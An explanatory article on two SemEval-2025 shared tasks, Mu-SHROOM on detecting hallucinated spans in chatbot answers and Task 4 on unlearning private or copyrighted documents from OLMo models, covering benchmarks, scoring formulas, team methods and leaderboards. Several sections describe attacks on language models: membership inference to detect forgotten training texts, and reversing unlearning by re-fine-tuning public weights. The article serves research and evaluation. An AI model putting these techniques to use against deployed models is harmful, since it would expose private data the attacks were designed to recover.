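# SemEval-2025 and its shared tasks on LLM unlearning and hallucination detection

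## The workshop and its two safety-relevant tasks

SemEval-2025 was the nineteenth International Workshop on Semantic Evaluation, a yearly research meeting about computer systems that analyse the meaning of language. It took place in Vienna on 31 July and 1 August 2025, alongside the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). SemEval consists of shared tasks, competitions in which all teams work on the same problem and the organizers score them on the same hidden test data. Of the eleven tasks in 2025, two relate to the safety of large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots. In Task 4, teams had to remove chosen content, such as a private person's address, from a trained model. In Task 3, called Mu-SHROOM, teams had to mark the false parts of model answers in 14 languages.

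The preface to the proceedings, SemEval (2025), dates the workshop's start to 1998, when it was called SensEval. It then focused on word-sense disambiguation, or working out which sense of a word a sentence uses, such as whether "bank" means a lender or the side of a river. In 2007 the workshop took its present name and expanded to other problems of meaning, and it has run every year since 2012. SIGLEX, the ACL's special interest group on the lexicon, sponsors it.

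Sara Rosenthal (IBM Research), Aiala Rosá (Universidad de la República, Uruguay), Marcos Zampieri (George Mason University) and Debanjan Ghosh (Analog Devices) chaired the 2025 edition. The proceedings contain 332 papers. The chairs sorted the tasks into four areas, none of which had "safety" in its name, and put Tasks 3 and 4 under "LLM Capabilities". The other nine tasks dealt with idioms in text and images, name translation, subject tagging for a library catalogue, corporate promises, retrieval of fact-checked claims, questions about tables, food hazards, narratives in online news, and emotion detection.

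### From proposal to proceedings

A SemEval task takes about sixteen months from proposal to workshop. For the 2025 edition, organizers had to submit a proposal of at most three pages by 31 March 2024. According to SemEval's *Call for Task Proposals*, reviewers judged proposals on novelty, likely number of participants, data quality, soundness of the scoring, value to later research, and ethics. The ethics criterion required organizers to avoid personally identifiable information. This was awkward for Task 4, which was about deleting personal data from a model, and its organizers used the phone numbers and addresses of invented people. Anyone proposing to rerun an earlier task also had to justify it, for instance with a new form of evaluation or a large increase in scale. This requirement was relevant to Mu-SHROOM, which followed a 2024 task.

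The chairs planned to announce their choices on 18 May 2024. Organizers then had to release sample data by 15 July and training data by 1 September. They also had to check that their human annotators agreed with each other well enough, settle the licences, and supply a scoring program and a baseline, which is a simple system for competitors to beat. The call's example baseline reads the data, guesses at random or always picks the most common answer, and prints its score. Organizers who missed crucial deadlines risked losing their task.

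According to Zampieri (2025), in *The 19th International Workshop on Semantic Evaluation*, the official competition ran from 10 to 31 January 2025, though each task could close earlier. Anyone may enter, alone or in a team, and entry is free, according to SemEval's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Usually, the organizers release the test items at the start of the window and teams submit their systems' outputs before it ends. In Task 4, teams instead submitted code, which the organizers ran. The task's organizers, Ramakrishna, Wan and colleagues (2025), explain in *SemEval-2025 Task 4* that a team with the secret test documents could have cheated.

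Teams had until 28 February to submit papers describing their systems, and task organizers had until 7 March to submit papers describing their tasks. Authors were to receive acceptance decisions on 31 March and submit final versions by 21 April. Proposals for SemEval-2026 were also due on 31 March, according to ACL's *First Call for Task Proposals*, so each yearly cycle begins before the previous one has finished.

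The rules for these papers affect how much readers can rely on them. A team that entered one task gets five pages for its first submission. The title must follow the pattern "Team Name at SemEval-2025 Task N", so names like AILS-NTUA and Mr. Snuffleupagus appear throughout the literature on the two tasks. SemEval's *Paper Submission Requirements* tell authors to give more space to analysis and replicability than to rankings. They also recommend ablation experiments, in which a team removes one component at a time to see how much it contributed. Participants review each other's papers and can see the authors' names. They look for scientific value, so a paper about a low-scoring system can still be accepted. This process is less strict than anonymous review by outsiders, which is a reason for caution when a team explains its own success. Writing a paper is optional, so the published record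 leaves out some systems.

Each task got a fifteen-minute talk on the first day of the workshop. The SemEval schedule lists Mu-SHROOM at 11:30 and the unlearning task straight after. Most teams presented posters, in the hall or online, and the second morning included an hour of talks for the best system papers.

SemEval's *Best Task, Best Papers!!* lists AILS-NTUA, a team from the National Technical University of Athens, as the winner of the award for best system paper of the whole workshop. The winning paper, by Iraklis Premptis and five colleagues, describes the team's entry in Task 4, on unlearning. The award goes to a paper that advances the understanding of a problem and its solutions, with strong analysis and a description clear enough for others to reproduce the work. The winner need not have the highest score in its task, although AILS-NTUA did. The same criteria apply to the award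 within each task, which for Task 3 went to UCSC, a team from the University of California, Santa Cruz. The prize for best task paper, which rewards a creative and rigorous dataset and evaluation together with a well-written overview, went to the organizers of Task 11, on emotion detection.

### Hallucination and the SHROOM series

A language model is a program that estimates how likely each possible token (a word or part of one) is to come next in a text. To write an answer, the program picks a token, adds it to the text, and repeats. Nothing in this process checks whether a statement is true, so the model can state a wrong date as fluently as a right one. Researchers call such errors hallucinations.

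The term "hallucination" has no agreed definition. In *SemEval-2025 Task 3*, the overview of Mu-SHROOM, Vázquez, Mickus and colleagues (2025) chose a narrow and workable one: content stating facts that a given reference text does not support. Their reference was Wikipedia, so in principle a correct statement that Wikipedia lacks could still be a hallucination, but annotators can check whether the text supports a statement. Vázquez and colleagues say the problem matters because of misinformation, the loss of users' trust, and a "snowball" effect, in which a model that has made a false claim and is asked for evidence often generates further false statements that fit the first.

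Eighteen people organized the task. The contacts were Raúl Vázquez and Timothee Mickus of the University of Helsinki, and the other organizers came from Helsinki and from institutions that included Charles University in Prague, the University of Milano-Bicocca, the Basque research centre HiTZ and the University of Pennsylvania. The task needed this range of organizers because it covered 14 languages, and for each language an organizer proficient in it led the creation of the test items. Forty-three teams made 2,618 submissions.

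Mu-SHROOM was the second of four editions so far. *SemEval-2024 Task 6* (Mickus, Zosa and colleagues, 2024) describes the first, SHROOM, which was in English only. Its 4,000 test texts came from systems that each did one task, either translating, paraphrasing, or defining a word. Five annotators labelled every text. Of the 42 teams, 26 wrote a paper. Most teams beat the baseline, but on the harder items even the top systems did no better than random guessing. For 2025 the organizers replaced the single-task systems with general-purpose chat models, added thirteen languages, and required teams to locate the error inside the answer.

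The two later editions moved to other workshops. *SHROOM-CAP* (Sinha, Gamba et al., 2025) describes a task on scientific publications that ran at a workshop in Mumbai in December 2025, with only five teams taking part. The task went back to a yes-or-no judgement on each text and covered nine languages, four of which (Bengali, Gujarati, Malayalam and Telugu) have comparatively little digital text for training. Performance differed between these four and the other languages, and Sinha and colleagues write that detection remains especially hard in the four.

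SHROOM-Visions, the 2026 edition, turned to models that answer questions about images. ACL's *Second CFP* scheduled the edition's workshop for 29 October 2026 in Budapest. In *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026*, Vázquez, Li and colleagues (2026) note that the test errors in earlier editions came from particular models, which soon go out of use. A detector's score may therefore reflect the quirks of a few obsolete systems more than general skill at finding errors. To address this, a third of the new test set consists of 1,600 answers with errors that people wrote on purpose, in Chinese, English, French and Italian. Teams had to locate and classify each error, for instance as an invented object or a miscount.

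Teams ranked in nearly the same order on the human-written errors as on a set of model answers selected with the help of another language model. Across languages and metrics, the rank correlations ranged from 0.86 to 0.97, where 1 means an identical order. Correlations with a random sample of model answers were lower and fell to 0.58 in one case, the scoring of error types in Chinese. Human-written errors therefore work fairly well as a substitute for real ones in showing roughly which detectors are good, but they are less reliable for comparing detectors that perform similarly.

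The English ranking was uncertain in any case. When Vázquez and colleagues randomly resampled the English test set many times and ranked the teams again each time, the leading team, TÜRKSAT, placed anywhere from first to tenth within the 95 per cent interval. SHROOM leaderboards from earlier years are probably similarly noisy. The best systems also had plenty of room for improvement. Of all the characters marked by either these systems or at least one annotator, about half were marked by both. Twenty-seven teams entered, bringing the total over four editions to 105 different teams. One of them, SmurfCat, has entered every time.

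### Unlearning and the organizers of Task 4

Task 4 concerns what a model has stored, and here a little more of the machinery matters. A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers inside it that training adjusts. The two models in Task 4 had about seven billion and one billion of them. Training works by reducing a quantity called the loss. For a text of $T$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$ and a model with weights $\theta$, the usual loss is

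$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

where $p_\theta$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. If that probability is 0.9 at every step, the loss is about 0.1. If it is 0.01, the loss is about 4.6. A low loss therefore means that the text hardly surprises the model. Training runs through an enormous body of text and nudges the weights, step by step, in whatever direction lowers the loss.

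Fine-tuning is further training of the same kind on a smaller, chosen set of texts, usually to give a finished model a skill or a manner. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) points out that fine-tuning changes the same weights that encode the model's knowledge and skills, though people often picture it as a thin layer on top of the original. The organizers of Task 4 used fine-tuning to teach the model the documents that teams would later have to remove.

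A model can memorize a text that it sees often enough in training, and later recite it. Ramakrishna and colleagues note that developers often discover this only after training, when they test the model. The memorized text may be a novel or someone's phone number. Authors may want their work removed on copyright grounds, and private individuals may have a legal claim to deletion. *Efficient machine unlearning with minimax optimality* (2026) names Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation and the California Consumer Privacy Act as sources of such a claim. It also mentions using unlearning to remove hazardous knowledge from a model.

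An operator could meet such a request in a database by deleting a row, but in a model the traces of one document are spread over weights that also serve everything else the model can do. Training a new model without the document would solve the problem, but is too expensive to do for every request. Unlearning is the attempt to remove the chosen content from the trained model without retraining it from scratch. The obvious risk is over-unlearning, which is damage to content or abilities that the model should keep, so the teams in Task 4 received documents to preserve as well as documents to erase. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), a survey of the methods, concludes that selective forgetting is possible but that most existing methods give up some practicality, completeness or robustness to achieve it.

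Nine researchers, including Anil Ramakrishna and Rahul Gupta, ran Task 4. Seven of them list an affiliation with Amazon AGI, a research group at Amazon, and three of those seven also hold university posts, at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), the Swiss institute EPFL and the University of Minnesota. Of the other two, Yixin Wan was at UCLA and Xiaomeng Jin at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. Amazon builds language models, so the group had a practical as well as a scientific reason to want a cheap way to delete information from them. About two dozen teams made more than 100 submissions.

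## How the unlearning task was built and scored

The organizers of Task 4 built their own benchmark, LUME ("LLM Unlearning with Multitask Evaluations"). It contains 1,387 short English documents: invented stories, invented biographies full of personal data, and real biographies from Wikipedia. In *LUME*, Ramakrishna, Wan and colleagues (2025) use the stories to represent copyrighted or inappropriate creative work and the invented biographies to represent private data. They use the real biographies to show how well a method works on text that people wrote.

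The organizers split each kind of document almost evenly between the forget set and the retain set. This makes the task harder because the model must retain about as much as it forgets, and the two sets look alike.

| Kind of document | Forget set | Retain set | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented short stories | 199 | 194 | 393 |
| Invented biographies with personal data | 203 | 202 | 405 |
| Real biographies from Wikipedia | 295 | 294 | 589 |
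| All | 697 | 690 | 1,387 |

### Making the documents

For each story, the organizers picked one of eight genres at random and took one to four character names from a name generator. The setting was a random city or, for fantasy, a town from a Dungeons & Dragons name generator. They then prompted Mixtral 8x7B, a language model from Mistral AI, to write a story of 150 to 200 words with that genre, setting and characters. The random names were meant partly to keep the stories varied, since without such prompts a model tends to repeat patterns from its training data. Two organizers read every story and dropped those that resembled earlier ones.

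Each invented person has a name, a birthday between 1964 and 1991, a phone number of ten random digits and an email address built from the name. The home address cannot exist, because its street comes from one US state and its city and postcode from another. The Social Security numbers all begin with 900, a prefix that no real person's number has. Mixtral turned each record into a short biography.

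The real biographies are 100 to 200 words long and come from Dolma, a public collection of text that the Allen Institute for AI used to train its OLMo language models. The teams had to apply unlearning to these same models.

Invented text tests unlearning more cleanly than a famous book does. Ramakrishna and colleagues give the example of MUSE, an earlier benchmark that uses Harry Potter chapters as a forget set, even though Wikipedia articles and social media posts discuss the same books. If a model can still name Harry's school after unlearning, the method may have failed, or the model may have learned the name from texts outside the forget set. A Mixtral story about made-up characters has no such second source. LUME's Wikipedia biographies share some of MUSE's weakness, since facts about a real person can appear elsewhere in Dolma. TOFU, another earlier benchmark, avoids the problem by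 using fictitious authors, but it contains only questions and answers about their lives.

### Two models and two probes

The organizers chose OLMo for its permissive licence and its public training data, which let researchers check what a model was trained on. They fine-tuned two versions, with seven billion weights (7B) and one billion (1B), on both the documents to be forgotten and those to be kept. Before any unlearning, both models could reproduce the documents perfectly.

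The organizers used two probes to test what a model still retained after unlearning. In one, the model had to complete a document. They cut each text at a random point in its second half, gave the model the part before the cut, and compared its continuation with the real one using ROUGE-L. This metric is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed. Ramakrishna and colleagues chose it because it gives weight to recall, meaning how much of the real ending appears in the model's output.

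The other probe is question answering. For the invented biographies, the organizers used templates such as "What is the birth date of John Smith?" to create five questions per person. For the stories and the Wikipedia biographies, Mixtral wrote a question with one short answer. In one example, the question is whom Catherina tried to protect from Marcile, and the answer is the city of Deadesius. The organizers then gave each question and its document to three language models, including Mixtral, and discarded the question if any of them answered it incorrectly. The unlearned model's answer counts as correct only if it matches the expected answer exactly, ignoring capitalization.

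The organizers used two probes on each of three kinds of document, in both sets, which gave twelve scores between 0 and 1. They subtracted the forget-set scores from 1 so that a higher number is always better.

### Submitting code instead of models

Teams had to submit code because an unlearning method needs the documents it has to erase. If the organizers had released the hidden documents, a team could have trained a fresh copy of OLMo on the retain set alone and submitted that model. It would have scored highly without any unlearning because it had never been trained on the forget set.

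The organizers therefore released part of the data in September 2024 for development and kept the rest private. Teams submitted Python scripts, which the organizers ran on the private forget and retain sets, using a machine with eight Nvidia A100 processors. They discarded runs that exceeded a time limit, which *Lacuna Inc. at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (Kudelya and Shirnin, 2025) gives as one hour. The LUME paper reports that, with standard methods on the same type of machine, one pass through a fixed sample of the data took a little over 100 seconds for the 7B model, so about 35 passes would fit in an hour.

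Each team could submit up to five scripts, and the best valid one counted. This encouraged teams to try different approaches, but also let them submit one method with several settings and keep whichever did best on the hidden data. Several teams had no machine with more than one processor of this kind, and the organizers had to modify almost all the submitted code by hand to make it run.

### The score, worked through

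The final score has three parts: the task aggregate, the membership inference score and a test of general knowledge. The 7B entry of AILS-NTUA, the winning team, shows how they fit together. Its twelve scores were:

| Kind of document | Forget: completion | Forget: questions | Retain: completion | Retain: questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented stories | 0.963 | 0.966 | 0.493 | 0.758 |
| Invented biographies | 0.986 | 0.998 | 0.995 | 0.990 |
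| Wikipedia biographies | 0.979 | 0.951 | 0.556 | 0.844 |

The task aggregate is the harmonic mean of these twelve numbers $s_1, \dots, s_{12}$:

$$\text{task aggregate} = \frac{12}{\frac{1}{s_1} + \frac{1}{s_2} + \dots + \frac{1}{s_{12}}} = \frac{12}{14.51} = 0.827$$

The ordinary mean of AILS-NTUA's scores would be 0.873. The harmonic mean is lower because it divides by the sum of the scores' reciprocals, which are larger for low scores. The team's weakest score, 0.493 for completing the stories that the model should have kept, adds 2.03 to that sum, while a perfect score adds 1. If that one score fell to 0.1, it would add 10, and the task aggregate would drop to 0.534, although the ordinary mean would still be 0.841. A single score of zero makes the whole aggregate zero, so a team cannot make up for very poor performance on the retain set by forgetting thoroughly.

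For the second part, the organizers ran a membership inference attack (MIA), which tries to tell from a model's loss on a text whether the model was trained on it. The "members" were Wikipedia biographies from the forget set, and the "non-members" were similar biographies that the fine-tuning had left out. The attack takes a low loss as a sign of membership. Its success is measured by the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen member has a lower loss than a randomly chosen non-member. An AUC of 1 means that the attack always ranks the two correctly, and 0.5 is what guessing would achieve. Below 0.5, the model finds the erased texts more surprising than texts it never saw. The organizers wanted an AUC of 0.5 and penalized deviations in either direction:

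$$\text{MIA score} = 1 - 2 \cdot |\text{AUC} - 0.5|$$

AILS-NTUA's MIA score was 0.847, which corresponds to an AUC of either 0.577 or 0.424.

The third part is accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, where AILS-NTUA's model got 0.443. The final score is the plain mean of the three parts:

$$\frac{0.827 + 0.847 + 0.443}{3} = 0.706$$

In the LUME paper, Ramakrishna and colleagues say they kept the parts unweighted for simplicity and left more robust ways of combining them to future work. The choice matters because the parts have very different ranges. The MIA score can be anywhere from 0 to 1, so it can change the final score by up to 0.33. MMLU accuracy among valid 7B entries could range only from 0.371, the organizers' minimum, to about 0.494, the model's accuracy before unlearning, so it could change the final score by only about 0.04.

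### The exclusion rule

The minimum was necessary because a method could ruin the model and still score well on the plain mean. Gradient ascent, the simplest unlearning method, trains the model to raise its loss on the forget set instead of lowering it. Nothing limits how far the loss can rise, so the method easily ruins the model. After ten passes in the LUME experiments, the 7B model answered questions with strings of question marks.

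Kudelya and Shirnin list the scores of a broken model. Its task aggregate is 0 because of the harmonic mean, and its MMLU accuracy is 0.269, close to the 0.25 expected from guessing among four options. But its MIA score is 0.912, because a broken model is about equally bad at predicting every text. Its final score is 0.394, higher than the fourth-placed team's 0.376. The model before unlearning would get only about 0.165, all of it from MMLU.

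The organizers therefore excluded any 7B entry whose MMLU accuracy was not above 0.371, which is 75 per cent of the original 0.494. This ruled out the entry from team SHA256, which had a final score of 0.711, slightly higher than the winner's, but whose MMLU accuracy had fallen to 0.275. Salas-Jimenez, López-Ponce and colleagues (2025) report in *GIL-IIMAS UNAM at SemEval-2025 Task 4* that they placed seventh of 14 valid participants, so many of the roughly two dozen teams had no valid entry, for this reason or others.

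No such rule applied to the 1B model, which scored close to chance on MMLU even before unlearning. The five best 1B entries all scored between 0.242 and 0.250 on MMLU. A third of the final score was therefore effectively constant for that model, so the ranking is weak evidence of whether a method preserves general ability.

### Weaknesses of the measures

The MIA formula treats both directions alike, so an AUC of 0.976 and an AUC of 0.024 both give a score of 0.048. The high AUC means the model has forgotten too little, while the low one means it has forgotten so aggressively that the erased texts stand out. Penalizing both is reasonable, since an attacker can exploit a low AUC by reversing the guess. *Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) confirms that such traces are a privacy risk. In tests on 258 unlearned models, an attack that looked for them identified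 forget-set examples with up to 99 per cent accuracy. However, a team cannot tell from the score alone which way to correct its method.

The runner-up, ZJUKLAB, had an MIA score of 0.048, which the organizers took as a sign that some of the content was still in the model. The team's own experiments make it at least as plausible that the model had forgotten too much. In *ZJUKLAB at SemEval-2025 Task 4*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe one model that forgot too much, with an AUC of 0.022 and a task aggregate of 0.968, and one that forgot too little, with an AUC of 0.818 and a task aggregate of 0.659. The submitted system merged two such models and had a task aggregate of 0.944.

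The attack also used only the Wikipedia biographies, not the stories or the invented personal data, although leaked phone numbers and addresses are the obvious privacy concern. Even for the biographies, 0.5 may be slightly too high a target. When Xu and colleagues ran the attack on the original OLMo model, without the organizers' fine-tuning, the AUC was 0.46. On their data, a method that restored the original model exactly would have an MIA score of 0.92.

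A model with a good MIA score can still be damaged. In the ZJUKLAB team's local tests, its system reached an almost ideal AUC of 0.501 and an MMLU accuracy of 0.480. But it answered with a long run of sixes both when asked for an erased email address and when asked which city the Eiffel Tower is in. Its accuracy on 50 such common-knowledge questions fell from 0.88 before unlearning to 0.35 afterward. MMLU probably did not reveal the damage because it is a multiple-choice test, so the model only had to pick from given options.

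The scoring's main omission is a comparison with a model that was never trained on the forget set, which is what unlearning is supposed to imitate. Research on unlearning outside language models usually makes this comparison. *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (2024) describes a 2023 competition on image models in which the organizers ran each entry 512 times and compared the results with 512 retrained models. Ramakrishna and colleagues explain that this is not always feasible for language models because retraining them is expensive.

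For the final LUME paper, the organizers used an approximation that needs less compute, fine-tuning OLMo on the retain set alone. They had designed the submission procedure to prevent this shortcut. The resulting model is a proper reference for the invented documents, which OLMo had never been trained on, but less so for the Wikipedia biographies, which were in OLMo's original training data. It answered none of the forget-set questions correctly but scored 0.2 on completing the forget-set documents. Its continuations were sensible and shared some names and story elements with the real endings.

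The task aggregate subtracts that 0.2 from 1, so a model that had never seen the stories would get about 0.8 for "forgetting" them. AILS-NTUA got between 0.963 and 0.986 on these probes, and ZJUKLAB got at least 0.980. The formula is flawed because a model can score higher by overlapping with the real text less than a model that had never seen it would, and the easiest way to do that is to write nonsense. If the 0.2 applied equally to all three kinds of document, even a model with perfect retention and no knowledge of the forget set would have a task aggregate of only about 0.94.

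The probes can also miss knowledge that remains. Xu and colleagues point out that a long answer can contain a secret email address and still have little overlap with the expected text. The exact-match rule would mark "Deadesius" wrong if the expected answer were "The city of Deadesius". A model may also produce on a second attempt information that was missing from its first. Cheng, Huang and Wang (2025), in *A Fully Probabilistic Perspective on Large Language Model Unlearning*, argue that judging a model by one fixed output makes unlearning look better than it is, and propose rephrasing each question and sampling many answers. *Leak@$k$* (2025) makes a similar case.

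Other critics have proposed tests that Task 4 did not include. Jeung, Yoon and No (2025), in *SEPS*, note that benchmarks test erased and retained content separately, whereas real users often mix the two in one prompt. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) examines whether fine-tuning the unlearned model on the forget set again can reverse the unlearning. This matters most for models with public weights, such as OLMo, because anyone who has some of the erased text can try to reverse the unlearning this way.

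## The unlearning systems and their results

Ramakrishna and colleagues ran four existing unlearning methods on the two models and gave the teams the results as baselines. Most teams built on one of these methods.

### The baselines and how they fail

Each baseline trains the model to lower a particular loss. In the table, $L_F$ is the ordinary training loss averaged over the forget set, and $L_R$ is the same loss averaged over the retain set. The scores are for the 7B model.

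| Method | Loss to lower | Task aggregate | MIA score | MMLU | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | $-L_F$ | 0 | 0.912 | 0.269 | 0.394 |
| Gradient difference | $-L_F + L_R$ | 0 | 0.382 | 0.348 | 0.243 |
| KL regularization | $-L_F + \mathrm{KL}_R$ | 0 | 0.916 | 0.269 | 0.395 |
| Negative preference optimization (NPO) | $L_{\mathrm{NPO}}$ | 0.021 | 0.080 | 0.463 | 0.188 |

Gradient ascent soon ruins the model because $-L_F$ has no lower limit. Gradient difference adds normal training on the retain set. This slows the damage, but the loss still includes $-L_F$, and MMLU accuracy fell below the organizers' minimum of 0.371. KL regularization instead penalizes the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's next-token probabilities on the retain set and those of the original model. At the organizers' settings, its scores were nearly the same as those of plain gradient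 ascent.

NPO changes the forgetting term itself. Bronec and Helcl (2025), in *Atyaephyra at SemEval-2025 Task 4*, give its loss as

$$L_{\mathrm{NPO}}(\theta) = \frac{2}{\beta}\, \mathbb{E}_F\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

where $x$ is a prompt from the forget set, $y$ is the text that should follow it, $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the original model's probability and $\beta$ is a positive constant. This loss cannot fall below zero, and its push fades as the model forgets. With $\beta = 0.5$, the value Bronec and Helcl used, NPO at first pushes as hard as gradient ascent. Once the text has become 100 times less probable than it was, the push is down to 18 per cent of that strength, and at 10,000 times it is 2 per cent. As $\beta$ approaches zero the fading disappears and NPO turns into gradient ascent.

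The NPO baseline kept most of its MMLU accuracy, but the harmonic mean of its twelve scores was 0.021, so at least one score was 0.021 or lower. The mean does not show whether this was due to incomplete unlearning or the loss of information the model should have kept.

The organizers trained both models with the same settings for every method, using ten passes through the data, batches of 32, and a learning rate (the size of each training step) of 0.00001. They found that the 7B model unlearned too much and the 1B model too little, since the 1B model could still reproduce nearly everything in both sets. The teams therefore had to find a better loss and the right unlearning strength for each model.

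### What the leading teams did

AILS-NTUA, the winning team, kept gradient difference and changed how it fed data to the model. Premptis, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2025), in *AILS-NTUA at SemEval-2025 Task 4*, split the forget set into chunks of 32 examples and trained on one chunk at a time, starting a new run of five passes for each. They paired each forget example with seven retain examples, cycling through the retain set in order.

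The team used one forget example for every seven retain examples partly because of its hardware. It had noticed that updating the model after each example worked unexpectedly well, perhaps because the update is then specific to the text being erased. But this left most of the eight processors idle, so the team gave one processor a forget example and the other seven a retain example each. Premptis and colleagues warn that a ratio close to one to one can make the model collapse.

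They also left the model's own weights untouched and trained a small add-on using low-rank adaptation (LoRA). For a weight matrix $W$, LoRA adds the product $BA$ of two thin matrices and trains only $A$ and $B$. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix in the 7B model has about 16.8 million weights. At the team's rank of 16, $A$ and $B$ together have 131,072, less than 1 per cent as many. Training therefore takes fewer computing resources, and the model can change less.

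In the team's tests, training on the data in chunks worked clearly better than training on all of it at once, though the best chunk size depended on the size of the dataset. The number of passes needed more careful tuning. The AUC of the membership inference attack was 0.94 with four passes per chunk, which meant the model had forgotten too little, and 0.29 with seven, which meant it had forgotten too much. The winner's high MIA score thus depended on stopping after the right number of passes, which the team found by trial and error on the public data.

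ZJUKLAB, from Zhejiang University, tried to reach the same balance by merging two LoRA add-ons, one that forgot too much and one that forgot too little. Xu and colleagues trained both by combining NPO on the forget set with ordinary training and the KL penalty on the retain set, but used different settings for each. They then merged them using TIES-merging, which sets the smallest changes in each add-on to zero (the team kept 80 per cent), identifies whether the dominant change to each weight is up or down, and averages only the changes in that direction. In the team's local tests, the merged model had a final score of 0.806, compared with 0.244 for a linear merge. Its final score on the hidden data was 0.487, mostly because its MIA score fell from 0.997 to 0.048.

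In *YNU at SemEval-2025 Task 4*, Chen, Luo and Tang (2025) of Yunnan University replaced every answer in the forget set with tokens drawn at random from the whole vocabulary. They then trained the model on these answers in the ordinary way, alternating with real examples from the retain set. This avoids negating the loss, so the loss has a floor. They reasoned that a model never trained on the forget set should respond to it at random. That is doubtful, because language models write sensible text even about people who do not appear in their training data.

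The scoring still favoured gibberish. When Chen and colleagues tried fluent replacement answers written by another language model, the 1B model's task aggregate fell from 0.952 to 0.632. They suspect that fluent text shares more word sequences with the original, which raises the ROUGE-L score and so counts as remembering.

SHA256, a team from Texas A&M University, looked for the part of the model that stores the facts. Agrawal and Huang (2025), in *SHA256 at SemEval-2025 Task 4*, ran 125 questions through the model three times each, including one asking for Federica Azure's Social Security number. In the first run, they recorded the model's internal state at every layer. In the second, they added random noise to the person's name so that the model answered incorrectly. In the third, they kept the noise but restored the recorded state at one layer and one token to see whether the right answer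 came back. It came back when the restored layer was one of the lowest six, layers 0 to 5 (the organizers' overview counts five).

The team then froze everything above those layers and trained with gradient difference, adding a weight $\alpha$ to the retain term:

$$L = -L_F + \alpha L_R, \qquad \alpha \approx 0.3 \cdot 6^{\Delta} + 0.8$$

Here $\Delta$ is how far the retain loss has risen since the first pass. The weight is 1.1 if the loss has not risen and 2.6 if it has risen by 1, so training puts more emphasis on preserving the retain set as the loss rises. The weight is kept between a fixed minimum and maximum. In local tests on the 7B model, training all layers cut accuracy on retain-set questions to 0.341, while training only the lowest six kept it at 0.946.

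Other teams tried further ways of keeping the loss in check or choosing what to change:

- Mr. Snuffleupagus used an adaptive version of RMU, which scrambles the model's internal representation of the text to be forgotten, on three later layers, where *Mr. Snuffleupagus at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025) locates facts such as phone numbers.
- iShumei-Chinchunmei, as Sun and Li (2025), in *iShumei-Chinchunmei at SemEval-2025 Task 4*, explain, minimized $1/L_F$ instead of $-L_F$, so that the incentive to forget shrinks as the loss grows.
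- Atyaephyra, the team of Bronec and Helcl, combined NPO with LoRA and switched the add-on off whenever it needed the original model's probabilities, which saved keeping a second copy in memory.

SHA256 and Mr. Snuffleupagus disagree about which layers to modify, and the competition did not settle the question. SHA256 had far higher aggregate scores on the task, but the teams also used different losses, so the gap may not come from the choice of layers. Restoring a layer's state shows that the information passes through that layer, but not that the layer's weights store it.

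### The leaderboard

Ramakrishna and colleagues count 24 teams in the body of their overview, though the abstract of the published version has 26. These are the top five for the 7B model, with the excluded SHA256 entry below them:

| 7B model | Task aggregate | MIA score | MMLU | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AILS-NTUA | 0.827 | 0.847 | 0.443 | 0.706 |
| ZJUKLAB | 0.944 | 0.048 | 0.471 | 0.487 |
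| YNU | 0.834 | 0.139 | 0.436 | 0.470 |
| Mr. Snuffleupagus | 0.387 | 0.256 | 0.485 | 0.376 |
| iShumei-Chinchunmei | 0.496 | 0 | 0.481 | 0.326 |
| SHA256 (excluded) | 0.964 | 0.894 | 0.275 | 0.711 |

The winner, AILS-NTUA, owed its lead entirely to its MIA score, since it trailed ZJUKLAB on both the task aggregate and MMLU. Only three teams had a high MIA score on the 7B model, and most teams scored near zero.

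The organizers read ZJUKLAB's low MIA score as a sign of too little forgetting, though too much is at least as plausible, as discussed above. Xu and colleagues suggest that the score fell because the hidden data differed from the data they had tuned on. The evidence is clearer for Mr. Snuffleupagus, whose model had probably forgotten too little. The team's own table lists 0.872 where the organizers list 0.256, which is exactly the score the formula gives for an AUC of 0.872.

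Agrawal and Huang attribute the drop in SHA256's MMLU accuracy to overfitting, arguing that the hidden dataset was about twice the size of the public one. But the benchmark has 4,394 examples and the organizers had released 2,780, so the hidden part should have been smaller than the public one, unless the organizers also ran the code on the public examples. Premptis and colleagues describe the hidden set as close in size to the public training data.

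At least two other teams had 7B scores that would have placed them fourth. *NeuroReset* (Bhavankar, Sevalia and colleagues) reports 0.420 and an "honorary mention", and *Cyber for AI at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (P and Garlapati, 2025) reports 0.409. Neither team is in the official top five, so the MMLU rule probably excluded them too.

For the 1B model, where no such rule applied, the top seven were:

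| 1B model | Task aggregate | MIA score | MMLU | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AILS-NTUA | 0.964 | 0.857 | 0.242 | 0.688 |
| SHA256 | 0.973 | 0.741 | 0.243 | 0.652 |
| Atyaephyra | 0.887 | 0.622 | 0.248 | 0.586 |
| Mr. Snuffleupagus | 0.412 | 0.793 | 0.250 | 0.485 |
| ZJUKLAB | 0.915 | 0.292 | 0.243 | 0.483 |
| GIL-IIMAS UNAM | 0 | 0.980 | 0.269 | 0.416 |
| YNU | 0.955 | 0.039 | 0.244 | 0.412 |

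GIL-IIMAS UNAM, from the National Autonomous University of Mexico, had a task aggregate of zero but finished ahead of YNU. The team worked out how the weights change when a model learns the forget set, then subtracted that change. Its zero aggregate and nearly perfect MIA score match the pattern of the ruined baselines, so the model was probably broken.

Luck also affected the rankings a good deal. A programming error made Atyaephyra's 7B entry stop after three passes instead of twenty, and the team fixed it only in time for the 1B round. Sun and Li ran out of computing power before the deadline and submitted a configuration that had a final score of 0.127 in local tests on the 1B model, against 0.421 for the one they would have preferred.

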